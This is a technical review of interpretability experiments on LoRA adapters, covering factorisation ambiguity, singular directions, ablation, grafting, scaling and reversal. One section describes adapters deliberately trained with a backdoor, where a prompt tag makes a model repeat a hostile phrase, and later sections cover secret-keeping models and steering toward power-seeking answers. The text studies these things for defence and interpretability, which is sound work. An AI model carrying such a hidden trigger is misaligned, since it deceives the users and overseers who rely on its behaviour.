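Rank-one terms look like the ideal component, since each has one input direction and one output direction. But above rank 1, the same update can be divided into terms in infinitely many ways. Let R be any invertible r × r matrix, and define B′ = BR and A′ = R⁻¹A. Then

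B′A′ = BRR⁻¹A = BA

For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors B′ = BR and A′ = R⁻¹A give the same ΔW as B and A, so the model produces the same output for every input, but the columns of B′ and the rows of A′ generally differ from the originals. When B and A have full rank r, every pair of factors with the same shapes and the same product has this form. If B′A′ = BA, the columns of B′ must span the same space as the columns of B, so B′ = BR for some invertible R. Substituting gives B(RA′ − A) = 0, and since the columns of B are independent, A′ = R⁻¹A.

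Take rank 2, leave out the constant α/r, and let R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Its inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]], so the columns of BR are b₁ and b₁ + b₂, and the rows of R⁻¹A are a₁ − a₂ and a₂. The update can then be written in two ways:

ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ

The same adapter update can be written as b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ or as b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ. Removing the second term leaves b₁a₁ᵀ in the first form and b₁(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ in the second. Suppose an input has a₁·x = a₂·x = 3. The full update adds 3b₁ + 3b₂ to the output. After the removal, the first form still adds 3b₁, but the second adds nothing. If the behaviour depends on b₁, the second term would appear unnecessary in the first form and essential in the second.

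The discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. Replacing the upper-right entry of R with t gives b₁(a₁ − ta₂)ᵀ + (tb₁ + b₂)a₂ᵀ. As t increases, both terms grow and nearly cancel, so deleting either one changes the update by an amount that grows with t. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that, depending on R, the change from deleting one term can have any Frobenius norm at or above the update's smallest nonzero singular value.

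Training isn't neutral between ways of dividing an update into terms, but the division stored in an adapter file as B and A isn't necessarily meaningful. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common optimisers change BA differently depending on how it is factored, so the stored terms depend partly on the optimiser and the starting values. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that ranking individual terms is meaningful only if training removes the freedom to choose R, and it uses a training method designed to do that. On two text-classification adapters, adding terms in the order the method learned recovered the update's squared norm much faster than adding them in random order. This is evidence of a stable order by size, but it doesn't show that each term has its own function.

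The same issue affects comparisons between training runs. *GPart* (2026) notes that rescaling the factors alone changes any distance computed from the columns of B or the rows of A. However, the column space of B and the row space of A are the same for every R, so *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares adapters by these spaces. An experimenter can also remove or keep a whole space without choosing R.

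### Noise on A and B

Noise tests have the same problem if the noise goes into the factors. Adding random matrices E_B to B and E_A to A changes the update by

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) − BA = BE_A + E_BA + E_BE_A

Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c leaves BA unchanged. But adding noise of the same size as before now changes the product by cBE_A + (1/c)E_BA + E_BE_A. With c = 10, noise in A has ten times its previous effect and noise in B has a tenth. Two experimenters with the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the adapter's input directions need to be more exact than its output directions.

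In an ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and tends to stay small. Li, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flat-LoRA* that perturbing the factors then acts mostly through A, within a small part of the full weight space. Their own method adds noise to the merged matrix W + BA during training to make the model more robust. The noise in each row is proportional to the row's norm, divided by the square root of the number of inputs so that wide matrices don't receive more output noise than narrow ones.

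A sensible way to test an adapter is to add a random matrix E to ΔW and report E's size as a fraction of ΔW's norm. To disturb only the response to the adapter's own input directions, an experimenter can first multiply E on the right by Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, which projects onto the row space of A and is the same for every choice of R.

### Rank-one adapters and singular directions

Training at rank 1 removes the ambiguity because R is then a single number. Multiplying b by R and dividing a by R leaves baᵀ unchanged, so every part of the rank-one reasoning adapter that Ward and colleagues trained is well defined. But as Masiak and colleagues note, a single direction then has to represent everything that fine-tuning changes in the matrix, so it may combine several functions. Retraining at rank 1 also produces a different adapter, so testing it doesn't explain how an existing rank-16 adapter works.

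For an existing adapter, the singular value decomposition gives terms that depend only on ΔW. If the singular values are all different, the terms are unique, since flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together doesn't change their product. If two singular values are equal, one can rotate the corresponding pair of directions freely. If they are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way, so almost identical adapters may have different terms.

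Unique terms still need not correspond to functions. Suppose an adapter has learned two functions, b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, where all four vectors have length 1. Let the output directions be perpendicular and the input directions 60 degrees apart. The singular values are then about 1.22 and 0.71, and the singular output directions are (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2. Each singular term mixes the two functions equally. Deleting the weaker term leaves

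½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ

which weakens both functions and makes each respond partly to the other's input. The decomposition requires perpendicular directions on both sides, and nothing in training ensures that the learned functions have them.

### Directions chosen by their effect on activations

The singular values also don't depend on which inputs occur. A term with a large singular value has no effect if the inputs have no component along its input direction. To account for this, one can run the prompts through the model, record the adapter's output z = ΔWx at every token, and average zzᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the output directions along which the adapter's average squared output on those prompts is largest. The eigenvectors are the same for every choice of R and unique if the eigenvalues are distinct.

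A large output can be irrelevant to the behaviour. If g is the gradient of the score m with respect to the matrix's output z, removing an output direction u changes m by approximately −(g·u)(u·z) at each token. To find the directions whose removal should change m most, average ½(gzᵀ + zgᵀ) over tokens and take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Because this is a gradient estimate, the experimenter should then remove the chosen directions and measure the actual change in m, on prompts that were not used to find them.

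### Learned-Basis LoRA

Another approach is to let training find the output directions and then freeze them. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) call their version Learned-Basis LoRA in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*. They train an ordinary adapter for a while, then write B as UC, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of B. They then freeze U and continue training C and A. Across 14 such conversions, accuracy didn't change at the switch, and the reconstructed matrices differed from the originals by at most 0.25%.

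The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with two seeds, 1,024 training examples per task and at most 256 test questions. To find which part of the update was useful, the researchers projected the B matrices of ordinary trained GSM8K adapters onto different sets of directions and tested the results without retraining. Qwen scored 61.3% with the full adapter and 32.4% as the base model. It scored 53.1% with only the part of the update inside the learned directions, 29.3% with only the part outside them, and 31.3% with only the part inside a random set of directions.

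The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks because the random directions retained only 0.6% of the update's energy (a measure based on squared size), while the learned ones retained 95.9%. Removing 99.4% of an update's energy should remove most of its effect. The results for the learned directions are more informative. On Qwen, removing the other 4.1% of the energy lowered performance by 8.2 points, more than a quarter of the adapter's gain, even though that 4.1% had no useful effect on its own. On Llama, a similar removal lowered performance by only one point.

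Sato's group also kept only the top two, four or eight learned directions in each matrix and continued training. In all 12 combinations of task, model and seed, two or four directions did at least as well as eight. On Qwen with GSM8K, the averages were 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight, differences of only a few questions. Because training continued after the cut, these runs show that two directions are enough to learn the task, but the original adapter may have used more.

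Removing one direction at a time from the full adapter is a more direct test. Removing Qwen's most important direction, in the query matrix of layer 30, lowered its GSM8K score by 14.3 points, but removing Llama's most important direction lowered its score by only 0.8. The paper emphasises that the strongest directions lie in late query, output and down matrices, but the adapters covered only those three kinds of matrix, in four layers, so the experiment could not have found strong directions in any other kind.

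Learned-Basis LoRA doesn't fully solve the uniqueness problem either. For any r × r rotation Q, replacing U by UQ and C by QᵀC leaves the update unchanged. Freezing U fixes the space of possible outputs, but the directions within it are still arbitrary. Sato and colleagues report mixed results from rotating the directions, so they don't claim that any one set is special.

*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) shows that a basis can work nearly as well as the learned one while pointing largely in other directions, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a successful basis. In its experiments, adapters with B frozen on leading singular directions did worse than ordinary LoRA. Using directions perpendicular to those that ordinary LoRA had learned recovered only 18% of that gap, with an interval that included zero. But directions with a squared cosine of one quarter to the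 learned ones recovered 91% of the gap on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 87% on a task about output format.

### Adapters with a sparse nonlinearity

Masiak and colleagues remove most of the freedom to choose R by changing the adapter. Their TopKLoRA computes Ax, sets negative entries to zero, then sets all but the k largest entries to zero and multiplies the result by B. If one mixed the entries of Ax with a general matrix R, these steps would keep different ones and the output would change. One can still reorder the terms or rescale them all by the same positive factor, but nothing else. However, the update is no longer a fixed matrix, so one cannot merge it into W.

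They trained such adapters to contain a backdoor, in which a tag in the prompt makes the model repeat a hostile phrase. They then looked for a small set of terms that would eliminate the phrase on every test prompt if removed, and preserve it if kept alone. In Gemma-2-2B, with k = 8 and five seeds, the median set contained 22.3% of the terms when the adapter covered one layer, 7.4% for nine layers and 3.4% for all 26. In ordinary LoRAs of the same rank, the figures were 89.3%, 69.4% and 41.2%.

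Part of that difference may come from the choice of terms. The ordinary adapters' terms were the ones training produced in B and A. Another R could make the smallest successful set larger or smaller without changing the model. Testing the ordinary adapters' singular terms would make the comparison fairer.

Even when the terms are well defined, several different sets of them can produce the same backdoor. In 11 further adapters, Masiak's group let the backdoor examples update only certain terms, so they knew where the behaviour had to be. Keeping all of those terms reproduced the backdoor in only two adapters, apparently because some of them suppress it when the rest of the adapter is off. But in all 11, some smaller set drawn entirely from those terms passed both tests.

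### Fine-tuning in the components of a parameter decomposition

A final option is to define the components before fine-tuning starts. Parameter decomposition writes a trained model's weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds on earlier methods that mostly dealt with toy models. It adds a requirement that the parts judged unimportant for an input stay unimportant even when an adversary chooses which of them to remove. Each part is a rank-one matrix Cᵢ, and fine-tuning can be limited to changing the factors mᵢ in front of selected parts. All the factors start at 1, so the update is

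ΔW = Σᵢ (mᵢ − 1)Cᵢ

Every term has directions that were fixed in advance, and an experimenter can remove it by setting its factor back to 1.

An exploratory case study in 2026 tried to destroy a 67-million-parameter language model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. Most of the 16 parts selected for their relevance to German had labels that referred to foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Training the scaling factor of that one part, which was in a value matrix, reduced German predictions to chance after about four tokens of German text, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. Rank-1 and rank-4 LoRAs needed 32 tokens to do the same. In the better of two solutions, the factor became negative, which reversed the part's effect instead of switching it off.

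The comparison of training data makes the decomposition look better than it should, because finding and labelling its parts had already used a great deal of German text. Although training penalised damage to English only, changing the single factor also left French and Spanish almost intact. The LoRAs usually damaged both, and so did a rank-one LoRA confined to the same value matrix, so location alone doesn't explain the difference. Changing the factor did damage Italian, and a closer look suggested that the supposedly German part also responds to Italian text.

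This kind of fine-tuning can only strengthen, weaken or reverse parts the base model already has. An ordinary LoRA can add input and output directions that match none of those parts, so there may be no useful way to describe its update in terms of them.

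## What have experiments that remove or insert adapter parts found?

In most published experiments, a fraction of the changes made by fine-tuning is enough to produce most of its effect. Which fraction matters depends on the task, and sometimes on the metric the experimenter chose.

### Model grafting

Researchers inserted parts of fine-tuned models into their base models before they began to take adapters apart. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then looked for the smallest set of changed weights that could still do each task. Their method, model grafting, gives every weight a mask value γ of 0 or 1 and builds the model

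θ = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Weights with γ = 1 take their fine-tuned values and all others keep their pretrained ones. To find a good mask, they started from the weights that had changed most and adjusted the mask by gradient descent to reduce the model's error on the task.

In the setting with the most training data, masks covering at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. The share of accuracy kept slightly overstates how much of the gain from fine-tuning the method recovers, because a model that guesses also gets some answers right. On QNLI, a two-way choice about whether a passage answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. If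 the pretrained model started at 50%, the graft recovered 91% of the gain.

Masks of this size did much worse when they were random or contained only the most-changed weights, so the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance here too. Grafting also made the models less overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.5 to 2.5 points on the one-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on the others. The 99.99% of changes that the mask left out had therefore affected the model, but mostly in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

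A mask found by optimisation selects a set of weights that is enough for the task, but the fine-tuned model may rely on a different set. Small grafts worked in models trained by plain gradient descent. In models trained on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser, they worked only when Panigrahi's group added a penalty on how far the weights moved.

In later experiments on adapters, the experimenter divides the adapter into layers or modules in advance instead of searching for a mask, and usually removes these parts from the adapted model. This reduces the risk of finding a set that works only because an optimiser searched for it. The later experiments also use large models that write long answers, whereas the earlier ones used small classifiers.

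### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

Ward and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on transcripts from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The adapter suits removal tests because each of its 448 parts is well defined. The table compares the whole adapter with versions that have all the attention parts or all the MLP parts turned off.

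| Benchmark | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Whole adapter | Attention parts off | MLP parts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 23.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 (math problems) | 83.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 59.1% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The adapter recovered between 73% (AIME 2024) and 90% (GPQA-Diamond) of the gain from full fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark. It has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model has weights.

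The adapter has only MLP and attention parts, so switching off one kind is the same as inserting the other into the base model. Each of the last two columns is therefore both a removal test and an insertion test. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the model with the full adapter solves 38 more than the base model. The gain is 33 with only the MLP parts and 5 with only the attention parts, so on this benchmark the two separate gains add up to approximately the full gain.

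The results differ on GPQA-Diamond, where the scores correspond to a gain of 18 questions out of 198. The MLP parts alone recover 5 and the attention parts alone recover 3. More than half of the gain appears only when both kinds are on, as with the AND gate described earlier, so removing either kind eliminates most of it.

Ward's group conclude that the adapter's MLP parts drive most of the change. The MATH500 results support this well, but on GPQA-Diamond, removing the MLP parts and removing the attention parts give scores only two questions apart. On AIME 2024, the model does worse than the base model when the adapter's MLP parts are removed, but the gap is only three questions out of 30 (4 correct against 7). The results have no confidence intervals. They also lack a matched random control, so part of the difference between MLP and attention could reflect the size of the updates.

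The team removed single parts and whole layers and ranked them by KL divergence. Of the 64 layers, layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP parts again mattered more than attention parts, and those in the gate matrices had the strongest average effect.

These rankings show where the adapter most changes next-token probabilities, which may not be where it most improves benchmark scores. Almost no computation follows layer 62, so later layers can do little to dampen a change made there. Such a change could well affect wording more than reasoning. Removing layer 62 and rerunning MATH500 would help settle this, but the team ran benchmarks only for the two large groups.

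They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features, on all 448 numbers together. A language model judged 62% of the features to have one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual parts. Many features were active on mathematical operators, formatting or words that control the flow of an argument. The features make the adapter's activity easier to describe, but the team didn't remove any of them, so their causal role is untested.

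The steering experiment mentioned earlier did not provide the causal evidence about the directions that it was meant to. When steered at more than 50 times the normal magnitude, the model tended to write "Wait," and backtrack, which is a reasoning behaviour. But a model that has learned to backtrack when its argument goes wrong might do the same after any large disturbance. Ruling this out would require steering by the same amount in random directions.

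Weak steering is consistent with the removal results. In the adapter, each part adds b(a·x), whose size varies from token to token, alongside the contributions of hundreds of other parts. Steering with a constant multiple of one b reproduces neither that variation nor the other parts' contributions. The parts may be effective together even if each has almost no effect alone.

A very small weight change is therefore enough to produce most of the benchmark gain in this model with this training data. This doesn't show that reasoning is located in the MLPs, or that full fine-tuning works through the same layers. The review of earlier work in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) lists other small changes that also bring out reasoning in ordinary models, including training only a bias vector in each layer or only certain modules.

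*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that the output matrix in attention is the key to reasoning. In the rank-one adapter, removing every attention update, including those to the output matrices, left 87% of the gain on MATH500, so those updates were mostly unnecessary there. An adapter confined to the output matrices might still learn the task, which would make them an alternative to the modules that preserved most of the gain here. A removal test on one adapter can't rule that out.

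### Oracles that stop naming a word

Removing parts of an adapter can also restore an ability that fine-tuning has weakened. This happened with the activation oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained, which have rank-64 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. The oracles read the activations of models that had each learned to give clues to one of five secret words (book, flag, leaf, moon or wave) without saying it.

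An oracle trained on the activations of the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf", although one would expect this training to help. Bersia and Gaintseva call this failure anti-reading. On models trained only on the clue-giving task, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to disregard the word because it was in the background of every training example while the correct answers were about something else.

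The failure occurs on the word each oracle was trained with. When a model with both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets was giving clues, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 from an oracle trained on the unmodified model. The moon oracle gave "moon" 0.143, compared with 0.320 from the same unmodified-model oracle.

The information also seems to reach the inside of the oracle. A simple classifier trained on the oracle's activations at layer 33 could identify the secret word far more often than chance, even when the oracle didn't say it. (The classifier may partly recognise which model the activations came from, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for similar classifiers trained on the secret-keeping models.)

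The table gives the full results of the removal tests described earlier. It lists the average probability that the intact oracle assigned to the secret word, then the factor by which each removal multiplied that probability.

| Secret word | Intact oracle | Layers 0–5 off | 6–11 off | 12–17 off | 18–23 off | 24–29 off | 30–35 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.244 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
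| flag | 0.253 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| leaf | 0.143 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| moon | 0.364 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| wave | 0.126 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 2.97 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

Removing the adapter updates from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of "flag" to about 0.73, which would usually make it the oracle's answer, but raised "leaf" to only about 0.29. In a separate analysis of activations from the leaf model, an oracle trained on the unmodified model gave "leaf" a probability of 0.63, so the removal probably undid only part of the failure. This comparison is rough because the leaf oracle itself scored 0.28 in that analysis but 0.143 on the 20 sets of activations in the removal test. The factors in the table are more reliable than the absolute probabilities because each compares the same 20 sets with and without the updates.

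Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that updates in the middle layers change how the oracle turns an activation into a word, and that layers 18 to 23 do this most consistently. Removing the updates in layers 12 to 17 helped all five oracles, and for "book" it helped most. This complicates their conclusion because those updates, like the ones in layers 0 to 5, act before the activations enter the oracle, so their effect can depend only on the question and the other text in the prompt.

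These earlier updates may make the oracle less likely to answer with a certain word whatever the activations contain, or they may prepare the later layers to ignore that word. One could test this by giving the oracle activations unrelated to the word and checking whether removing the updates in layers 12 to 17 still makes the word more likely. If it does, part of the apparent failure to read the activations would be a general bias against one answer.

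The six-layer blocks were removed only one at a time, so the present results don't show whether the two blocks in layers 12 to 23 contribute to one mechanism or separately. Removing both together would test this, because removing the second block should raise the probability further if they contribute separately but add little if they share a mechanism.

### Which layers an adapter needs

Experiments on other tasks also tend to find the strongest effects away from the first layers, but results for the last layers vary. Perlman and colleagues tested the attention updates of RankLLaMA-7B, the 32-layer search-ranking model described earlier, in every window of six consecutive layers. Removing the updates in layers 13 to 18 hurt the ranking most. Keeping the attention updates in only one window raised NDCG, the ranking score, by more than 0.4 when that window was within layers 10 to 18, which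 is over half of the full gain of 0.712.

That 0.4 overstates the effect of the attention updates in the window. Perlman's group measured the gain relative to the original base model but left the MLP updates on, so the gain includes whatever those updates achieve on their own. A better baseline would be a model with all the MLP updates and no attention updates. The same issue may explain why keeping any single attention layer gave nearly the same gain, except for layers 14 and 29. The comparison between windows is sound because every window was tested with the same MLP updates.

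The removal tests don't have this problem, because they start from the full adapter. They also show that several attention heads between layers 19 and 32 did marginally better on the 50 test queries with their base weights, so fine-tuning may have made those heads slightly worse for the task.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, switched off all the adapter updates above a chosen layer. They trained adapters for Phi-2, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on question answering, math, summarization and translation. They chose the cut-off layer using validation data and measured the result on separate test data. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1 model, switching off the updates above about layer 15 to 20 worked best on all four tasks.

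With the upper updates turned off, the Llama-3.1 model's accuracy on GSM8K went from 73.1% to 74.3%. This gain is 16 questions out of 1,319, about one standard error, so it's safer to conclude that the upper updates were unnecessary for getting the right answer than that turning them off helped, though Chen's group present such results as consistent improvements. The gain in translation was larger, from 33.0 to 35.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

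They also trained new adapters on only the lower 20 layers of the same model, which scored 73.9% on GSM8K and 33.3 in translation, close to the full adapter. The lower layers can therefore learn the tasks alone, but the extra gain in translation came only from training adapters on all the layers and then switching off the upper ones. The lower updates must have developed differently when trained with the upper ones, so retraining part of an adapter is not a safe substitute for inserting that part.

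Results from the game-playing adapter in *From LoRA to Language* suggest that a model's success and the way it achieves it can depend on different layers. With the full adapter, the model won 90% of its games and followed the trained rule in 90%. With updates only in layers 9 to 18, it still won 83% but followed the rule in only 52%. With updates only in layers 0 to 8, it won 48% and never followed the rule. With updates only in layers 19 to 27, it won 50% and followed the rule in 48%.

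In the same study, parts of another adapter, for the text-based game ALFWorld, did better alone than the full adapter. The model won 77% of games with the full adapter, 93% with only the updates in layers 9 to 18, and 97% with only the MLP updates. *From LoRA to Language* cautions that differences of a few games are within noise, but if this test also used 60 games, the gap between 77% and 97% is 12 games. Some of the attention updates may well have been harmful.

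MLP updates helped more than attention updates in this study and in the rank-one reasoning adapter, but this doesn't hold for every task. Perlman and colleagues cite earlier experiments on several ranking models in which attention updates helped more. This is not surprising, because ranking a document requires comparing its words with those of the query, and only attention can move information between them. Attention updates also differ in importance. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* removed the query, key and value updates separately in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that removing the value updates had the largest effect.

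### What KL divergence and task scores reveal

Ward and colleagues found large effects in late layers, specifically layers 44 to 46 and layer 62 of a 64-layer model, while Chen and colleagues could switch off roughly the upper 40% to 50% of an adapter without losing accuracy. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different models, training data and scores, and many changes that raise KL divergence leave accuracy unchanged.

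Formatting changes, for example, affect these scores differently. Chen's group found that with the upper updates turned off, models tended to answer in ordinary sentences instead of the short form used in the training data. For Phi-2, the share of question-answering responses that contained the correct answer rose from 62.8% to 65.6%. A score that also penalises extra words tended to fall. In the same model's summaries, overlap with the reference text fell from 33.7 to 32.5, while the rating from a language-model judge rose from 71.2 to 72.5. KL divergence from the full adapter would have shown a change in all of these cases.

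An important change can also produce only a small average KL divergence. For example, in a 1,000-token solution, removing one component might change the probabilities at a single decisive token, with a divergence of 2 there and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.002. Removing another might slightly change the wording throughout, with a divergence of 0.01 at every token. The second component would score five times higher, but only removing the first would be likely to change the answer.

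KL divergence computed on a fixed text also misses effects that appear only when the model generates its own text. A different word early in a solution can lead the model to a different method, and the later tokens then have little in common with the original ones. Benchmark scores include these effects, but they also depend on chance during generation, so experimenters need many questions or repeated samples.

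Benchmarks are too coarse to measure the effect of very small components. The rank-one adapter's gain on MATH500 is 38 problems. If its 448 parts contributed equally and independently, removing one would lower the score by less than a tenth of a problem. In that case, no practical number of test questions could rank the parts, whereas KL divergence gives a measurable number for each.

It makes sense to use the two measures in sequence. For the reasoning adapter, one could rank all 448 parts by KL divergence, remove the top 50 together, and measure accuracy. As controls, one could remove 50 low-ranked parts with updates of similar size and, separately, add random changes that produce the same KL divergence as removing the top 50. If removing the top 50 lowered accuracy much more than either control did, the ranking would have identified parts that matter for reasoning as well as for word choice.

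## What do scaling, reversing and specially trained adapters show?

Removal and insertion tests measure the behavioural score m only with a component fully on or fully off. A scaling test also measures m between those two points and beyond them, at weights that training never produced, to give a curve of m against λ.

### What the shape of the curve means

If m reaches its maximum at λ = 0.5 and stays there, the adapter has about twice the strength required for the behaviour. Removing any one component may then have little effect, as with the OR gate described earlier. A flat top on the curve is therefore a sign that removal tests will understate what each component does.

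Thresholds are harder to interpret because the choice of score can produce them. For example, if the logit of the right answer minus that of the only plausible wrong answer is −3 + 5λ, this difference rises in a straight line with λ. The probability of the right answer follows an S-shaped curve, from 5% at λ = 0 to 50% at 0.6 and 88% at 1. Accuracy on the question jumps from 0 to 1 at λ = 0.6, although nothing in the model changes abruptly there.

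Even a straight line is weak evidence of a simple mechanism. The output of one adapted matrix, (W + λΔW)x, is exactly linear in λ. If two adapted matrices follow each other with nothing in between, their joint output is

W₂W₁x + λ(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁)x + λ²ΔW₂ΔW₁x

At λ = 0.1, the last term is at 1% of its full size and the middle term is at 10%. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a whole transformer. A layer's activations depart from a straight line by at most λ²/2 times a constant that measures their curvature. Any smooth curve therefore looks straight near λ = 0, whatever the adapter does.

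### The range in which the model stays coherent

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) measured how far a weight update can be scaled. For each of five styles (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour), they trained two Llama2-7b adapters, one on texts from each extreme. They then combined the two adapters' updates as tΔW₊ + (1 − t)ΔW₋, added the result to the model's weights, and used a classifier to score the model's continuations of 1,000 writing prompts.

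All five scores rose smoothly between t = 0 and t = 1. The rise was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour had plateaus. The scores are probabilities, so some flattening near 0 or 1 is unavoidable. Many of the trends continued to about t = −1 and t = 2, beyond which the scores changed unpredictably. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, began to rise sharply at about the same points. A classifier assigns a score even to incoherent text, so the scores mean little beyond these points.

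The usable range can be much narrower. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) scaled a LoRA for an image model and found a sharp loss of the original content between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1, and erratic style scores at 1.5. It attributes this to weight changes in general, which seems too strong given the smooth curves from Llama2-7b. The number of layers involved may matter more. *LARA* (2026) trained a related kind of adapter on the residual stream. Six modules spread across the layers fitted the data better than one, but scaling them past the trained strength made the model deteriorate faster.

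An experimenter can use a separate task to set a limit in advance on how far to scale an update. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) subtracts an update only as far as the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It chooses the largest of four nonzero scales, provided that scale and every smaller one pass a safety limit on calibration data. This guards against picking a scale that passes by luck when a smaller one fails. The rule chose full strength for 17 of 24 adapters, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. It was not clearly better than always using 0.75 (a difference of 0.38 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.86).

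### Similar curves from different interventions

If only λ changes between runs, any systematic change in m comes from the update. A graded response across many values of λ also makes it unlikely that the effect at λ = 1 was an accident of that setting. This is good evidence that the update causes the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the update does so.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Why Steering Works*. They trained three kinds of intervention on one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: a LoRA on one MLP matrix, an unrestricted update to the same matrix, and a constant vector added to the residual stream. The interventions targeted psychopathic answers, power-seeking and ten concepts from a steering benchmark. Each prompt had two matched answers, only one of which showed the target trait or concept. The "preference" score is the log of the ratio between the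 two answers' probabilities. The "utility" score is the log-odds of the sum of those probabilities, and is meant to measure whether the model still gives sensible answers.

All three interventions produced curves of similar shape. Preference changed linearly for small λ, then flattened out. Utility was highest near λ = 0 and declined in both directions. The interventions can't be doing exactly the same thing, because a constant vector adds the same thing to every token whereas a LoRA's contribution depends on the input, but the shape of the curves doesn't distinguish them.

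Xu's group suggest that the decline occurs because strong interventions push activations outside the region where the later layers work reliably. A formula based on this idea fitted most curves with R² above 0.95. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable parameters and would fit many smooth curves. On held-out prompts, R² fell to 0.70 for one of the Qwen LoRAs. The utility score is also imperfect, since it falls whenever the model moves to a third answer, even a good one.

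### Reversing an update

Negative values of λ provide a check that positive ones can't. Replacing λ with −λ reverses the linear part of the effect but leaves the λ² part unchanged. One can therefore split the response into two parts:

directional part = ½[m(λ) − m(−λ)]

symmetric part = ½[m(λ) + m(−λ)] − m(0)

Suppose accuracy is 60% in the base model, 70% at λ = 1 and 40% at λ = −1. The directional part is 15 points and the symmetric part is −5 points. General damage lowers accuracy whichever way the weights move, so it appears mainly in the symmetric part.

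Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues made reversal a standard technique in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), using full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, multiplied the resulting weight change by a scale chosen on validation data, subtracted it from the original model, and classified 1,000 generated texts.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
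|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Reversed weight change | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random change of equal size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The model in the last row is the worst in the table, but it has the best toxicity score because its output is no longer language and so is rarely toxic. The random change did not affect toxicity, but it also left perplexity unchanged, so it may have been too weak. The same may be true of other random updates matched only by norm.

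The same team's image experiment has a better control, because reversal and the random change reduced accuracy on a separate control task equally. With the large version of the image classifier CLIP, each reduced it from 75.5% to 72.9%. Reversal lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while the random change lowered it only to 60.9%.

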